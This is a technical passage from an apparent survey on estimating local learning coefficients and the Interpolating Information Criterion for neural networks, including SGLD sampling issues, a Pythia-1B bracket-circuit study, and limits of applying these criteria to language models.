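WBIC averages the loss over the whole tempered posterior, and no known method can reliably sample that posterior for a network with millions or billions of weights. With so many weights, nearly any random change of useful size raises the loss sharply, so the Metropolis algorithm accepts only tiny steps. Methods that follow the gradient of the loss move faster, but their convergence proofs do not cover neural networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that these proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, usually linear in distance. The paper proves that the squared-error loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so even with two layers the gradient grows as the cube of the distance.

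In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed sampling only near the parameters that training found. Their estimate excludes the rest of the posterior, but it describes the network that someone will use.

### The local estimate

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained setting w\* is the learning coefficient λ computed from nearby settings alone. Lau and colleagues estimate it by

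$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where the average is over a tempered posterior whose prior is a Gaussian centered on w\*. The precision α of this prior sets the strength of the localization. The formula follows from the gamma distribution behind WBIC, in which the total excess loss has mean λ/β. Multiplying the average rise in total loss by β therefore gives λ. Rearranged, the formula says that nL_n(w\*) + λ̂ log n is WBIC for the neighborhood of w\*.

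By Watanabe's theory, the estimate is correct on average as n grows, under three main conditions. The neighborhood must be bounded, w\* must have the lowest loss on new data within it, and no equally good parameter setting in it can have a smaller coefficient. The usual procedure fails the first condition because it uses a Gaussian prior, which has no boundary.

### Sampling with noisy gradients

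The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with a pull back to the starting point and added noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,g_t + \alpha(w_t - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here ε is the step size, g_t is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and η_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The procedure is:

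1. Start at the trained weights w\*.
2. Draw a batch, record its loss at the current weights, and compute the gradient.
3. Update the weights by the formula above.
4. Repeat for thousands of steps and discard the early ones.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by nβ.

In SGLD, the gradient lowers the loss while the noise pushes the weights in random directions. For a small enough step size, the two balance so that SGLD visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Unlike Metropolis, SGLD never rejects a step, so it doesn't correct the error from a finite step size.

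### Step size, temperature and localization

The direction with the largest curvature limits the step size. Along a direction with curvature h, each update multiplies the current displacement by 1 − ε(nβh + α)/2, and the walk diverges if this factor falls below −1. With a million observations, nβ is about 72,000. If the largest curvature is 10 and α = 1, ε must be below about 0.0000056. A completely flat direction then takes roughly 360,000 steps to settle, longer than most runs. If the run is too short, directions with slight curvature contribute less than they should. Some samplers reduce this problem by giving each weight its own step size, based on the size of its recent gradients.

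Temperature and localization decide which directions count at all. For a quadratic loss with curvatures h_j, the exact answer is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_j \frac{n\beta h_j}{n\beta h_j + \alpha},$$

which is half of MacKay's effective-parameter count at this temperature and depends on β and α only through the ratio nβ/α. The table shows what single directions contribute when n is one million.

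| Excess loss along the direction | α = 1 | α = 100 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u²/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.0001 × u²/2 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| u⁴ | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.002 |

The correct contributions are ½, ½ and ¼. Strong localization removes gently curved directions, along with the fourth-power directions that distinguish λ from a count based on curvature. Weak localization lets the walk leave the region the estimate is supposed to describe.

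The estimate also depends on the baseline L_n(w\*), which causes trouble when w\* is not a minimum, and in the middle of training it never is. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the case of a linear loss with gradient g. The samples move to points with lower loss than w\*, and the estimate becomes −(nβ)²‖g‖²/α. With nβ = 72,000, α = 100 and ‖g‖ = 0.001, this is about −52, although no learning coefficient can be negative.

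Imai's formula, which estimates λ from the variance of the loss, does not use the baseline. But the same slope adds 52 to its estimate, and noise from evaluating the loss on small batches inflates it further. Cai measures this noise by evaluating several batches at the same weights, then subtracts it. In five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. From then until pass 100, the raw estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate rose from a mid-training low. An analyst using the raw estimate to compare these stages of training would have gotten the direction of the trend wrong.

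### Deep linear networks with known coefficients

Testing the estimator fairly requires networks whose λ is known exactly. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can represent only what a single layer could, but its best parameter settings form complicated intersecting surfaces. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among these settings. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000 whose true function has rank 250, the formula gives λ ≈ 373,000. BIC would use half of the ten million parameters, or five million.

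Hitchcock and Hoogland used this formula to test five samplers on networks of roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. They started each sampler at an exact minimum at the most degenerate settings, where surfaces of equivalent settings cross. Each sampler took 50,000 steps on a data set of a million points, with localization strength 1, and they averaged over the final tenth of the steps. They repeated this for 100 networks of each size.

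Every sampler had a mean relative error near zero at some step size. But a substantial fraction of plain SGLD runs failed numerically at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was unclear at 100,000 parameters, clear at 10 million and narrower at 100 million.

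Hitchcock and Hoogland also calculated how often the estimates put two networks' coefficients in the correct order. On the larger networks, the adaptive samplers again did well over a wider range of step sizes. They ordered networks correctly even at some step sizes too small to give accurate estimates. A run that has not settled may underestimate every coefficient and still rank the networks correctly.

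Accuracy also depended on the kind of minimum. In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD estimated the learning coefficient accurately at typical minima but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical minima, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. The errors may therefore not cancel in a comparison of two networks whose minima differ in degeneracy.

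The benchmark is easier than real use, partly because the experimenters knew the correct answers and could see which step sizes gave them. The analyst of an ordinary network doesn't know the answer, so RMSProp-SGLD has a practical advantage: it fails obviously when the step size is too large, while plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong number. Hitchcock and Hoogland also saw this difference in a four-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models. The benchmark is also easier because λ in a deep linear network always equals half the number of constrained directions in its neighborhood. It therefore has no cases where λ is smaller than that because the loss rises only as a fourth power in some direction, as in Watanabe's three-parameter example.

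### Exact values and upper bounds derived in 2026

New formulas provide a few more reference points. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, study the part of a transformer that decides how strongly each position in the input attends to the others. It multiplies two matrices of size e × k, where e is the width of the network's internal vectors and k is a smaller number, the head dimension. As in reduced-rank regression, only the product of the two matters, which leaves k² directions flat. If the true product has full rank k, and every change to the product changes the attention pattern, then

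$$\lambda = \frac{2ek - k^2}{2}.$$

For e = 768 and k = 64, this is 47,104, only 4% less than half the raw parameter count. Low rank lowers the coefficient much more than symmetry does. If the true product has rank 32, Aoyagi's formula gives 35,712 at the most degenerate setting. These values assume that all other weights stay frozen and that the model can represent the truth exactly.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and explains it as a shopping problem. Suppose the true output is zero and the network has ten surplus tanh units, with one input, one output and no offsets. The ten incoming weights are a budget of 10. One item is for sale at each of the prices 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which are the powers in the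 series for tanh. The budget buys the first three items and a seventh of the fourth, or 22/7 items in total. This total is the bound on 2λ, so λ is at most about 1.57, whereas BIC uses 10 in its place. The bound matches Aoyagi's earlier exact values for networks with one input, but it can be too high for two or more inputs, so an estimate below it is not necessarily wrong.

### Training stages and grokking

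Most uses of the LLC follow one network through training. As Kurumadani recounts, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of transformers and used its changes to divide training into stages, many of which coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behavior. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. George Wang and colleagues varied the weights of one head at a time and followed how the heads took on different roles. Other researchers have since estimated the LLC of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and related it to how far a network can be compressed.

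Grokking is a more specific test. A network that groks fits its training data early, predicts new data poorly for a long time, and then improves abruptly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) explains this as a move between two regions that both fit the training data. In the first, the network memorizes the examples and the LLC is high, while in the second it has learned the general rule and the LLC is low. When two regions have equal training loss, their local free energies differ by the difference in λ times log n. With 5,000 examples and a difference of 100 in λ, this is about 850. To offset it, the memorizing region's log loss would have to be lower by 0.17 per example, which is impossible once both losses are near zero.

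Cullen and colleagues derive λ for networks with K hidden units that square their input and learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. At typical solutions, λ = K(3p − 1)/2 unless the network is very wide. For p = 97 and 200 units, λ is 29,000, close to half the parameter count, because rescaling each unit is the only way to vary the weights continuously without changing the loss. Under further conditions, a solution with only 100 distinct units would have half that coefficient, so learning a rule that needs fewer distinct units can lower λ.

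In their experiments, the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization, and its course varied with how severe the grokking was under different training settings. This supports the explanation, but the theory predicts only which region the posterior favors as n grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed data set as training continues. Cullen and colleagues therefore leave the timing of the move between regions to be explained by the dynamics of training.

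### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

None of these studies shows whether a component's LLC reflects its importance in a language model of realistic size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this in Pythia-1B, which has 154 publicly released training checkpoints. The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads, with about 2 million weights each, and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately and have about 34 million weights each.

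The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket first among all tokens 59.5% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Ji and colleagues first found the circuit, the set of components that carry out the task, without using any geometry, by switching components off, restoring them one by one, and tracing the information each one wrote. The circuit has 26 components in five stages, which encode the brackets, keep track of the open ones, read the required type, map it to a closing bracket, and shape the prediction. On new strings, removing the signals that encode the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same dimension left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

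They then checked how far SGLD moves the weights. The table gives the typical displacement as a multiple of the typical size of a weight. A run counted as preserving predictions if it stayed within strict limits on changes in output probabilities, loss and accuracy. The last column gives the full model's average loss during sampling at the final checkpoint. Before sampling, its loss at that checkpoint was 1.38.

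| SGLD settings | Displacement | Runs that preserved predictions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| α = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| α ≤ 0.1, nβ = 1.77, ε ≤ 0.000025 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| α = 1,000,000, ε = 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The first two rows use the standard localization and temperature of a widely used software library. In the first row the loss fell because the sampler was in effect training the model further on the test strings. At the standard settings, 21 to 24 of the 24 combinations of component and checkpoint gave negative estimates. In the third row the loss approached 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. Only extreme localization preserved the predictions, but the loss gradient then had almost no influence on the sampler, so the samples were random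 noise around the trained weights.

The study used the settings in the third row to track the estimate through training. The full model's curve was almost a mirror image of its ordinary loss, with a correlation of about −0.99. If sampling destroys the predictions, the sampled loss is roughly the same at every checkpoint, so the estimate rises whenever the ordinary loss falls. This accounts for most of the curve over all of training, but for less than half of its variation after step 2,000. Ji and colleagues did not repeat the check on the small transformers in which others had found stages. Even so, an LLC curve is weak evidence of a stage until someone checks that the sampled networks still make nearly the same predictions as the original.

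### What the geometry of Pythia-1B showed

Ji and colleagues calculated the estimate from curvature to stay close to the trained weights. They measured each component's loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and removes the baseline problem. Then they approximated the Fisher spectrum of each of the 144 components at each of the 154 checkpoints and put it into the quadratic formula given earlier, with weights measured in units of their typical size.

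The estimate never leveled off as the ratio nβ/α increased, because the spectrum has no gap. It would have leveled off if the data constrained a definite number of directions. At the final checkpoint, raising the ratio from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplied the estimate by about 4, as did raising it from 100,000 to one million. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4, so no value in this range stands out as the component's λ.

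Ji and colleagues also calculated how much the estimate changes because the loss is not exactly quadratic. At a ratio of 10,000, the typical correction was 0.03%, so in the region where Pythia-1B keeps its predictions, the estimate is very nearly half of MacKay's count. This is consistent with singular learning theory, whose λ describes losses arbitrarily close to the minimum. But the higher-order behavior that makes λ differ from a curvature count had almost no effect at any scale the study could measure reliably.

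At the final checkpoint, the study compared the estimate with the effect of ablation, which is how far the model's predictions shift when a component's output is set to zero. This comparison used a Metropolis sampler instead of SGLD, with nβ/α at only 10. On the bracket task, the rank correlation was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified a circuit, it was 0.16 overall and slightly negative among the heads.

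Both figures reflect total curvature more than the number of directions. At such a low ratio, the estimate is nearly proportional to the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues, and the two ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. The results also depended on the choice of units, although the true λ does not. When the sampler perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to its typical size, the correlations with ablation rose to 0.86 on the task and 0.56 on natural text.

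During training, the median correlation between changes in a component's total curvature and changes in its ablation effect was 0.51, after adjustment for loss, weight size and training step. Most of this was a trend common to the whole model, since pairing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all the components gave 0.50. The count at a ratio of one million was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 for the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 for the median. But the correlation was only 0.09 for components inside the circuit, where the count would have been most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component gains influence by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which raises curvature but not the count.

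A much simpler measure, the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled up or down, did better than either. Its correlation with changes in the ablation effect was 0.97. The close match is unsurprising, since ablation scales the output all the way to zero, but this measure needs no sampling and no choice of temperature.

Estimates for single components can also miss redundancy. The eight attention heads in the first layer do overlapping work, and removing all of them at once does far more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the summed effects of removing each head (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

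### Comparing estimates and using them as penalties

The evidence supports the LLC mainly as a relative measure. Comparing checkpoints of one network with the same data and sampler settings cancels errors that affect every estimate equally. The linear-network benchmark shows that correct orderings are easier to obtain than correct values. The comparison still requires similar kinds of minima and samples that preserve the predictions. A ranking would be more credible if runs with different step sizes, temperatures and localization strengths agreed on it.

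Computing an absolute penalty requires a far more accurate λ̂, because the free energy multiplies λ̂ by log n. For the ten-layer linear network with λ ≈ 373,000, a 1% error in λ̂ shifts the penalty by about 52,000 at a million observations. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.05 in training loss per observation, which is enough to reverse many comparisons between architectures. Errors in λ̂ are also multiplied by log n when checkpoints are selected by estimated free energy.

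The localization strength α is a larger problem because it is a sampler setting rather than a property of the network. In Pythia-1B, reducing α tenfold can quadruple a component's estimate, and therefore its penalty. Until the estimate levels off over some range of α and β, its absolute size depends as much on the analyst's settings as on the network.

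## The Interpolating Information Criterion for models that fit their data exactly

Singular learning theory assumes that the amount of data grows while the model stays fixed. In deep learning, the number of parameters d is often larger than the number of observations n, and then many parameter settings fit every training point exactly. Statisticians call such a setting an interpolator. For example, the model w₁ + w₂ fits a single observation of 1 whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so its interpolators form a line. In general, each observation adds a constraint that usually removes one dimension, so the interpolators form a surface of d − n dimensions.

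The training loss is zero everywhere on this surface, so the data can't be used to choose among its points. The choice depends on the prior or on the training method's bias toward certain solutions. For example, gradient descent on a linear regression, if it starts from zero, converges to the exact fit whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean norm.

A model that fits its training data exactly can still predict well, as double descent showed. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) points out an earlier sign of this in boosting, which adds simple predictors one after another. Boosting's predictions on new data kept improving after its fit to the training data had stopped changing. AIC and BIC are unreliable for models that fit exactly, so in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023), Hodgkinson, van der Heide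 and colleagues estimate the marginal likelihood in the limit where the fit becomes exact.

### Bayesian duality

Laplace's method fails on the original integral because the likelihood has a flat surface of best settings where the method needs a peak. Hodgkinson and colleagues avoid this by integrating over outputs. Let f(w) be the list of numbers that the model outputs on the training inputs. With m outputs for each of n inputs, the list has N = mn entries. The argument has four steps:

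1. The likelihood depends on w only through f(w), so group together all the settings that give the same outputs z.
2. Add up the prior density over each group, dividing it at each setting by √det(DDᵀ). Here D is the Jacobian, the N × d matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The division converts volumes in parameter space into volumes in output space. Where the outputs change quickly, a small region of parameters spreads over a large region of outputs, which lowers the density.
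3. The sums form a probability density φ\*(z) over the outputs. It is the distribution of outputs from a network whose weights come at random from the prior.
4. Multiply φ\*(z) by the likelihood of the labels given z, and integrate over z. The result equals the original marginal likelihood exactly.

Hodgkinson and colleagues call this equivalence Bayesian duality. The dual model has one parameter for each output, collected in z, and different values of z always give different predictions. Its likelihood therefore has a single peak, where z equals the observed labels y, and Laplace's method works. As the assumed noise goes to zero, the peak narrows and the marginal likelihood becomes φ\*(y), the density that the prior gives to the observed labels. In the example of w₁ + w₂, if each parameter has a normal prior with variance τ, the output has variance 2τ. Duality replaces an integral over the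 plane with the value of the output's normal density at 1.

For a neural network, φ\*(y) is still an integral over the surface of interpolators, so the derivation uses Laplace's method again, this time along the surface. Let the prior be proportional to e^(−R(w)/τ), where R is a penalty such as ½‖w‖² and τ sets the prior's width. As τ shrinks, the prior weight on the surface concentrates around w\*, the interpolator with the smallest penalty. The order of the two limits matters because if the noise and the prior's width shrink at the same rate, the posterior instead concentrates on a setting of w that fits the data less closely but has a smaller penalty.

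### The criterion and its terms

Write w̄ for the prior's peak. The two approximations give a free energy of

$$F \approx \frac{R(w^*)-R(\bar w)}{\tau} + \frac N2\log 2\pi\tau + \frac12\log\det(DD^\top) + \frac12\log\kappa,$$

where κ describes the shape of the surface. Hodgkinson and colleagues choose the τ that minimizes this expression, 2[R(w\*) − R(w̄)]/N. Multiplying by 2/N and dropping constants gives the Interpolating Information Criterion (IIC), for which lower is better:

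$$\mathrm{IIC} = \log\left[R(w^*)-R(\bar w)\right] + \frac1N\log\det(DD^\top) + \frac1N\log\kappa - \log N.$$

The first term measures prior misfit, the distance between the best exact fit and the prior's peak. It replaces the likelihood term in BIC, since every candidate fits the data perfectly. The misfit enters through a logarithm because τ adapts to it. A solution farther from the peak needs a wider prior, and the extra width adds a penalty for each of the N outputs.

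The determinant measures sharpness, which is high when small changes in the weights produce large changes in the outputs. For squared error, DDᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian of the training loss at an exact fit, up to a constant factor. It therefore captures the curvature in the constrained directions and omits the flat ones. The full Hessian includes the flat directions, so its determinant would be zero. In deep learning, DDᵀ is the neural tangent kernel of the trained network.

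The curvature term compares how fast the penalty rises along the surface at w\* with how fast it rises around the prior's peak. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and must output 1 for an input of 1. The exact fits form the hyperbola ab = 1, and the points closest to the origin are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. The hyperbola bends away from the origin, so near these points the penalty ½(a² + b²) rises twice as fast along it as along its tangent line. κ is therefore 2, which raises the IIC by log 2, or 0.69.

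The last term, −log N, also comes from the choice of τ. It is the same for every model scored on the same data, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

We can also check the second approximation on the two-weight network. At the chosen width, τ = 2, the exact prior density of the label is 0.147, while the formula gives 0.171 if we count both closest points. The theorem assumes that w\* is unique. A network's symmetries usually create copies of it, but if the copies are isolated, they only multiply the result by their number. The choice of τ is a larger concern, because the error is known to vanish only as τ goes to zero, and the criterion sets τ by the formula above. The theorem doesn't bound the error at that τ, and in a real network the surface can have millions of dimensions.

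### A worked example with two data points

In linear regression with the penalty ½‖w‖², the surface is flat, κ is 1 and D is the feature matrix X. The criterion becomes

$$\mathrm{IIC} = 2\log\lVert w^*\rVert + \frac1n\log\det(XX^\top) - \log n.$$

The prior gives the labels an exactly normal distribution with covariance τXXᵀ, so everything here is exact except the dropped constants and the choice of τ.

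The table compares three models, each with at least three features, on n = 2 examples with labels y = (1, 1). The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products of the examples' feature vectors, and ‖w\*‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The −log n term is −0.69 for all three models.

| XXᵀ | ‖w\*‖² | 2 log‖w\*‖ | ½ log det(XXᵀ) | IIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[4, 0], [0, 4]] | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| [[4, 2], [2, 4]] | 0.33 | −1.10 | 1.24 | −0.55 |
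| [[4, −2], [−2, 4]] | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.24 | +0.55 |

The model in the second row represents the two examples as similar, so equal labels are likely under its prior, and a short weight vector can produce them. The model in the third row represents the examples as near opposites, so producing equal labels requires a weight vector √3 times as long. The two determinants are equal, so sharpness alone could not distinguish these models.

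Multiplying an IIC difference by n/2 gives the difference in free energy. For the last two rows, this is 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The multiplier grows with the amount of data, so with 50,000 examples and one output each, an IIC difference of 0.01 becomes a free energy difference of 250. A small numerical error in the IIC can therefore reverse a result that looks decisive.

Rescaling the features doesn't change the criterion. Multiplying every feature by c shrinks the weights by the same factor, so the first term falls by 2 log c. The determinant grows by a factor of c²ⁿ, so the second term rises by 2 log c. A ranking of models by weight size alone or sharpness alone would depend on the units of the features.

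### Tests on random and polynomial features

In the pure-noise regression used earlier to illustrate double descent, the average IIC falls from 1.61 to 0.37 to 0.04 as the number of features rises from 110 to 200 to 1,000. The IIC falls along with the test error, unlike MacKay's effective-parameter count.

Hodgkinson and colleagues ran a similar check on real data. They repeatedly drew 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and fitted linear regressions on random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the pixels. Averaged over 100 draws, BIC for d < n and the IIC for d > n together followed the double-descent shape of the test error. They left out the region around d = n and compared models only by their number of features. They describe the test as a minimum requirement for any criterion in this regime.

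In 2026, Hu and Hodgkinson extended the linear formula from the p = 2 case above to penalties of the form Σ|w_j|^p. With p = 1, the penalty used by the LASSO method, the best exact fit usually has at most n nonzero weights, and the penalty has a corner there, so Laplace's method does not apply. The derivation replaces the curvature term with the volume of the set of weight changes that leave every training prediction unchanged and raise the penalty by less than one unit. A larger volume lowers the IIC.

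The result for p above 2 has two problems. It applies only up to d = np/(p − 2), which for p = 3 means three times as many features as data points. Beyond that, the approximate free energy keeps falling as τ grows, so no best τ exists. The printed formula also contains an algebraic error, because the proof replaces a determinant over the d − n directions within the surface with a product over all d weights. As a result, multiplying every feature by c changes the score by (2 − p) log c, although the marginal likelihood at the best τ cannot change. The same rescaling leaves the scores for p = 1 and p = 2 unchanged. Comparing those two penalties requires restoring the constants their formulas omit, which are 2 and 2.84 respectively.

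Hu and Hodgkinson computed the scores on eight data sets, using varying numbers of random Fourier features. On six image data sets, the rank correlation between the IIC and test error was at least 0.996 for all three penalties tested (p = 1, 2 and 3). On the small scikit-learn digits data set, it was between 0.94 and 0.99. On a data set for predicting body temperature from infrared images of faces, it was 0.85 for p = 1 and about 0.8 for the other two, with wide error margins.

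The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because only the number of features varied within each one. If test error falls steadily as features are added, any score that also falls steadily will rank the models in the same order, including the negative of the number of features.

An experiment with polynomial features is more informative, because polynomial regressions often show no second descent, so a criterion that only favored larger models would fail on them. On the temperature data, Hu and Hodgkinson found that the IIC of these models did not keep falling and that its curve followed the test error. They report no correlations for this experiment, but it shows that the IIC depends on the kind of features as well as their number.

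For p = 2 and p = 3, extra features lowered the first of the two main terms by allowing smaller weights, but raised the other by increasing the sharpness. For p = 1, both terms fell. Hu and Hodgkinson suggest that this may help explain why penalties that favor sparse solutions often work well.

### The PAC-Bayes version

None of this guarantees low error on new data. Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, try to supply a guarantee with a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on average test loss that holds with high probability over the choice of training data. For squared error, one output per example and large n, it says that

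$$2\,\mathbb{E}[L(w)] \le 1 + \log 2\pi + \mathrm{IIC} + P + \frac2n\log\frac1\delta.$$

The average on the left is over the posterior as the noise goes to zero. P depends on how much the training loss at the prior's peak varies between data sets, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The inequality cannot hold in general as stated. Dividing every label by 100 lowers the IIC by 9.2. If a model's IIC was 0 before, the right-hand side would then be about −6.4, since P also becomes very small, but squared error is never negative.

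The problem is that a PAC-Bayes bound includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, and this divergence becomes infinite as the noise goes to zero. In that limit, the posterior concentrates on the surface of exact fits, which has zero volume under the prior. The free energy stays finite because it is minus the log of a probability density, whose value depends on the units of the labels. The bound also sets τ from the trained solution, but standard PAC-Bayes theory requires a prior chosen before the data arrive.

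The IIC can still rank models fitted to the same labels, because a change of units shifts all their scores equally. The reasons to trust that ranking have to come from the marginal likelihood and from experiments.

### Conditions that deep networks may not meet

Hu and Hodgkinson write that the original criterion applies to "virtually all" large neural networks in practice. The duality step is very general, but a large number of parameters is not enough for the formula to apply.

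The Interpolating Information Criterion requires an exact fit at finite weights. Most classifiers can't meet this requirement because they train on cross-entropy, the log loss on the labels, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Hodgkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this case and suggest using a squared-error score for the predicted probabilities instead. That doesn't fully solve the problem if the network produces its probabilities with the usual softmax function. Softmax probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1, and because they always sum to one, their Jacobian cannot have full rank. A classifier that outputs plain numbers and trains on squared error avoids both difficulties.

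The Jacobian needs full rank because otherwise det(DDᵀ) is zero. This requires at least as many parameters as outputs, which is a stronger condition than d > n. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so a classifier produces 1.28 billion outputs across the training set. The image classifier ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters, or about 20 per image but only one per 50 outputs.

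Duplicate examples also break the condition. In the two-point example, if the off-diagonal entry of XXᵀ is a, the IIC is ½ log[(4 − a)/(4 + a)]. It falls from −0.55 at a = 2 to −3.3 at a = 3.99, and goes to minus infinity as the examples become identical. A few nearly identical images with the same label can therefore greatly affect the score.

The analyst must also know the penalty R. In ridge regression R is explicit, but training a deep network involves an unknown preference that depends on the optimizer, the starting weights and many other choices. The theory does not yet specify the form of this preference, which is called the implicit regularizer. Assuming a Gaussian prior makes the formula computable, but the trained network may then not be the w\* that the derivation requires.

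Choosing R after training would make the criterion meaningless. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that every interpolator minimizes some penalty, such as the squared distance from its own trained weights. With that penalty, the prior misfit is zero and the IIC is minus infinity for any network.

### Whether language models interpolate

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. For each token of training text, a language model outputs one number for every entry in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 entries or more. If it trains on 20 tokens per parameter, it has at least a million outputs per parameter, while the IIC requires fewer than one. An exact fit would also require the model to predict every next token with certainty, which is impossible when the same passage appears in the data with different continuations.

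Estimates of memory capacity support the same conclusion. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured how much random data GPT-style models could store and found about 3.64 bits per parameter. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could therefore store about 0.18 bits per token. Even a good model's remaining uncertainty about ordinary text is usually well over one bit per token, so the model doesn't have enough capacity to memorize the information it can't predict. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of transformers trained on random labels, though it presents its measurements as amounts stored, not upper limits.

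*How much do language models memorize?* predicts from its scaling laws that, for most modern large language models, tests cannot reliably tell whether the average passage was in the training text, because the models were trained on too much data. It would be easy to tell if the models fitted that text exactly.

Networks trained on smaller datasets come closer to meeting the IIC's assumptions. For example, a large model fine-tuned with squared error to give one score to each of a few thousand texts could easily have more parameters than outputs and fit every score exactly. The IIC might apply there if the analyst can justify a prior centered on the weights the model had before fine-tuning.

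### Attempts to compute it for deep networks

The closest thing to a test of the criterion on deep networks covers only the sharpness term. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) computed log det(DDᵀ) for several image classifiers in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*. For ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images and ten classes, DDᵀ has 500,000 rows and columns. Their direct method, which keeps most of the matrix on disk, took 8.8 days and cost $364. For ImageNet, the matrix would fill 13.1 exabytes.

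They also developed an approximation that takes much less computation. Adding one image to the data multiplies the determinant by a factor that reflects how poorly the earlier images predict the new one. In their networks, this factor fell roughly as a power of the number of images. Their program, FLODANCE, fits this trend to the first 5,000 images and extrapolates to all 50,000. For ResNet50, it came within 0.02% of the direct result, took an hour and a half, and cost $4. A standard randomized method was off by 55%.

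The direct result used as the reference also contains rounding error. Rounding can distort the smallest eigenvalues, which strongly affect a log determinant, or even make them negative. Ameli and colleagues used 32-bit precision because the usual 64 bits was not feasible for the full matrix. On samples small enough to compute at both precisions, the results differed greatly. The table gives the log determinant per image, averaged over five trained networks.

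| Network and sample | 64-bit | 32-bit | FLODANCE, from 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | −0.49 | 2.32 | 0.53 |
| ResNet18, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | −15.5 | −12.1 | −13.6 |
| MobileNet, 2,500 MNIST images | −81.0 | −69.4 | −62.3 |

For ResNet9, the 32-bit error of 2.81 per image amounts to about 1,400 in free energy over 1,000 images and is 14 times the standard deviation between the five networks. The error varied little from one ResNet9 to another, so it might cancel in comparisons within one architecture. But it was 0.6 per image larger for ResNet18, which would bias a comparison of the two toward ResNet9 by about 300.

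Ameli and colleagues say that their methods make routine use of the IIC possible in deep learning, but in their experiments they compute only the determinant. They do not compute the prior misfit or the curvature term, or compare any score with test error. The curvature term could be the hardest to compute. Its matrix has one row for each dimension of the surface of interpolators, which means more than 20 million rows for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Apparently no one has published an experiment that ranks trained deep networks by the complete criterion.

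## Marginal likelihood, description length and PAC-Bayes bounds

The IIC estimates the marginal likelihood only for networks that fit their data exactly. For other networks, we can try to compute the marginal likelihood directly, without a penalty based on d or λ. We can also compare networks by the number of bits needed to transmit the training labels using each network, or by a guaranteed upper limit on each network's error. The definitions of these scores do not require identifiable parameters, but some of the approximations that make them practical to compute cause problems in singular models.

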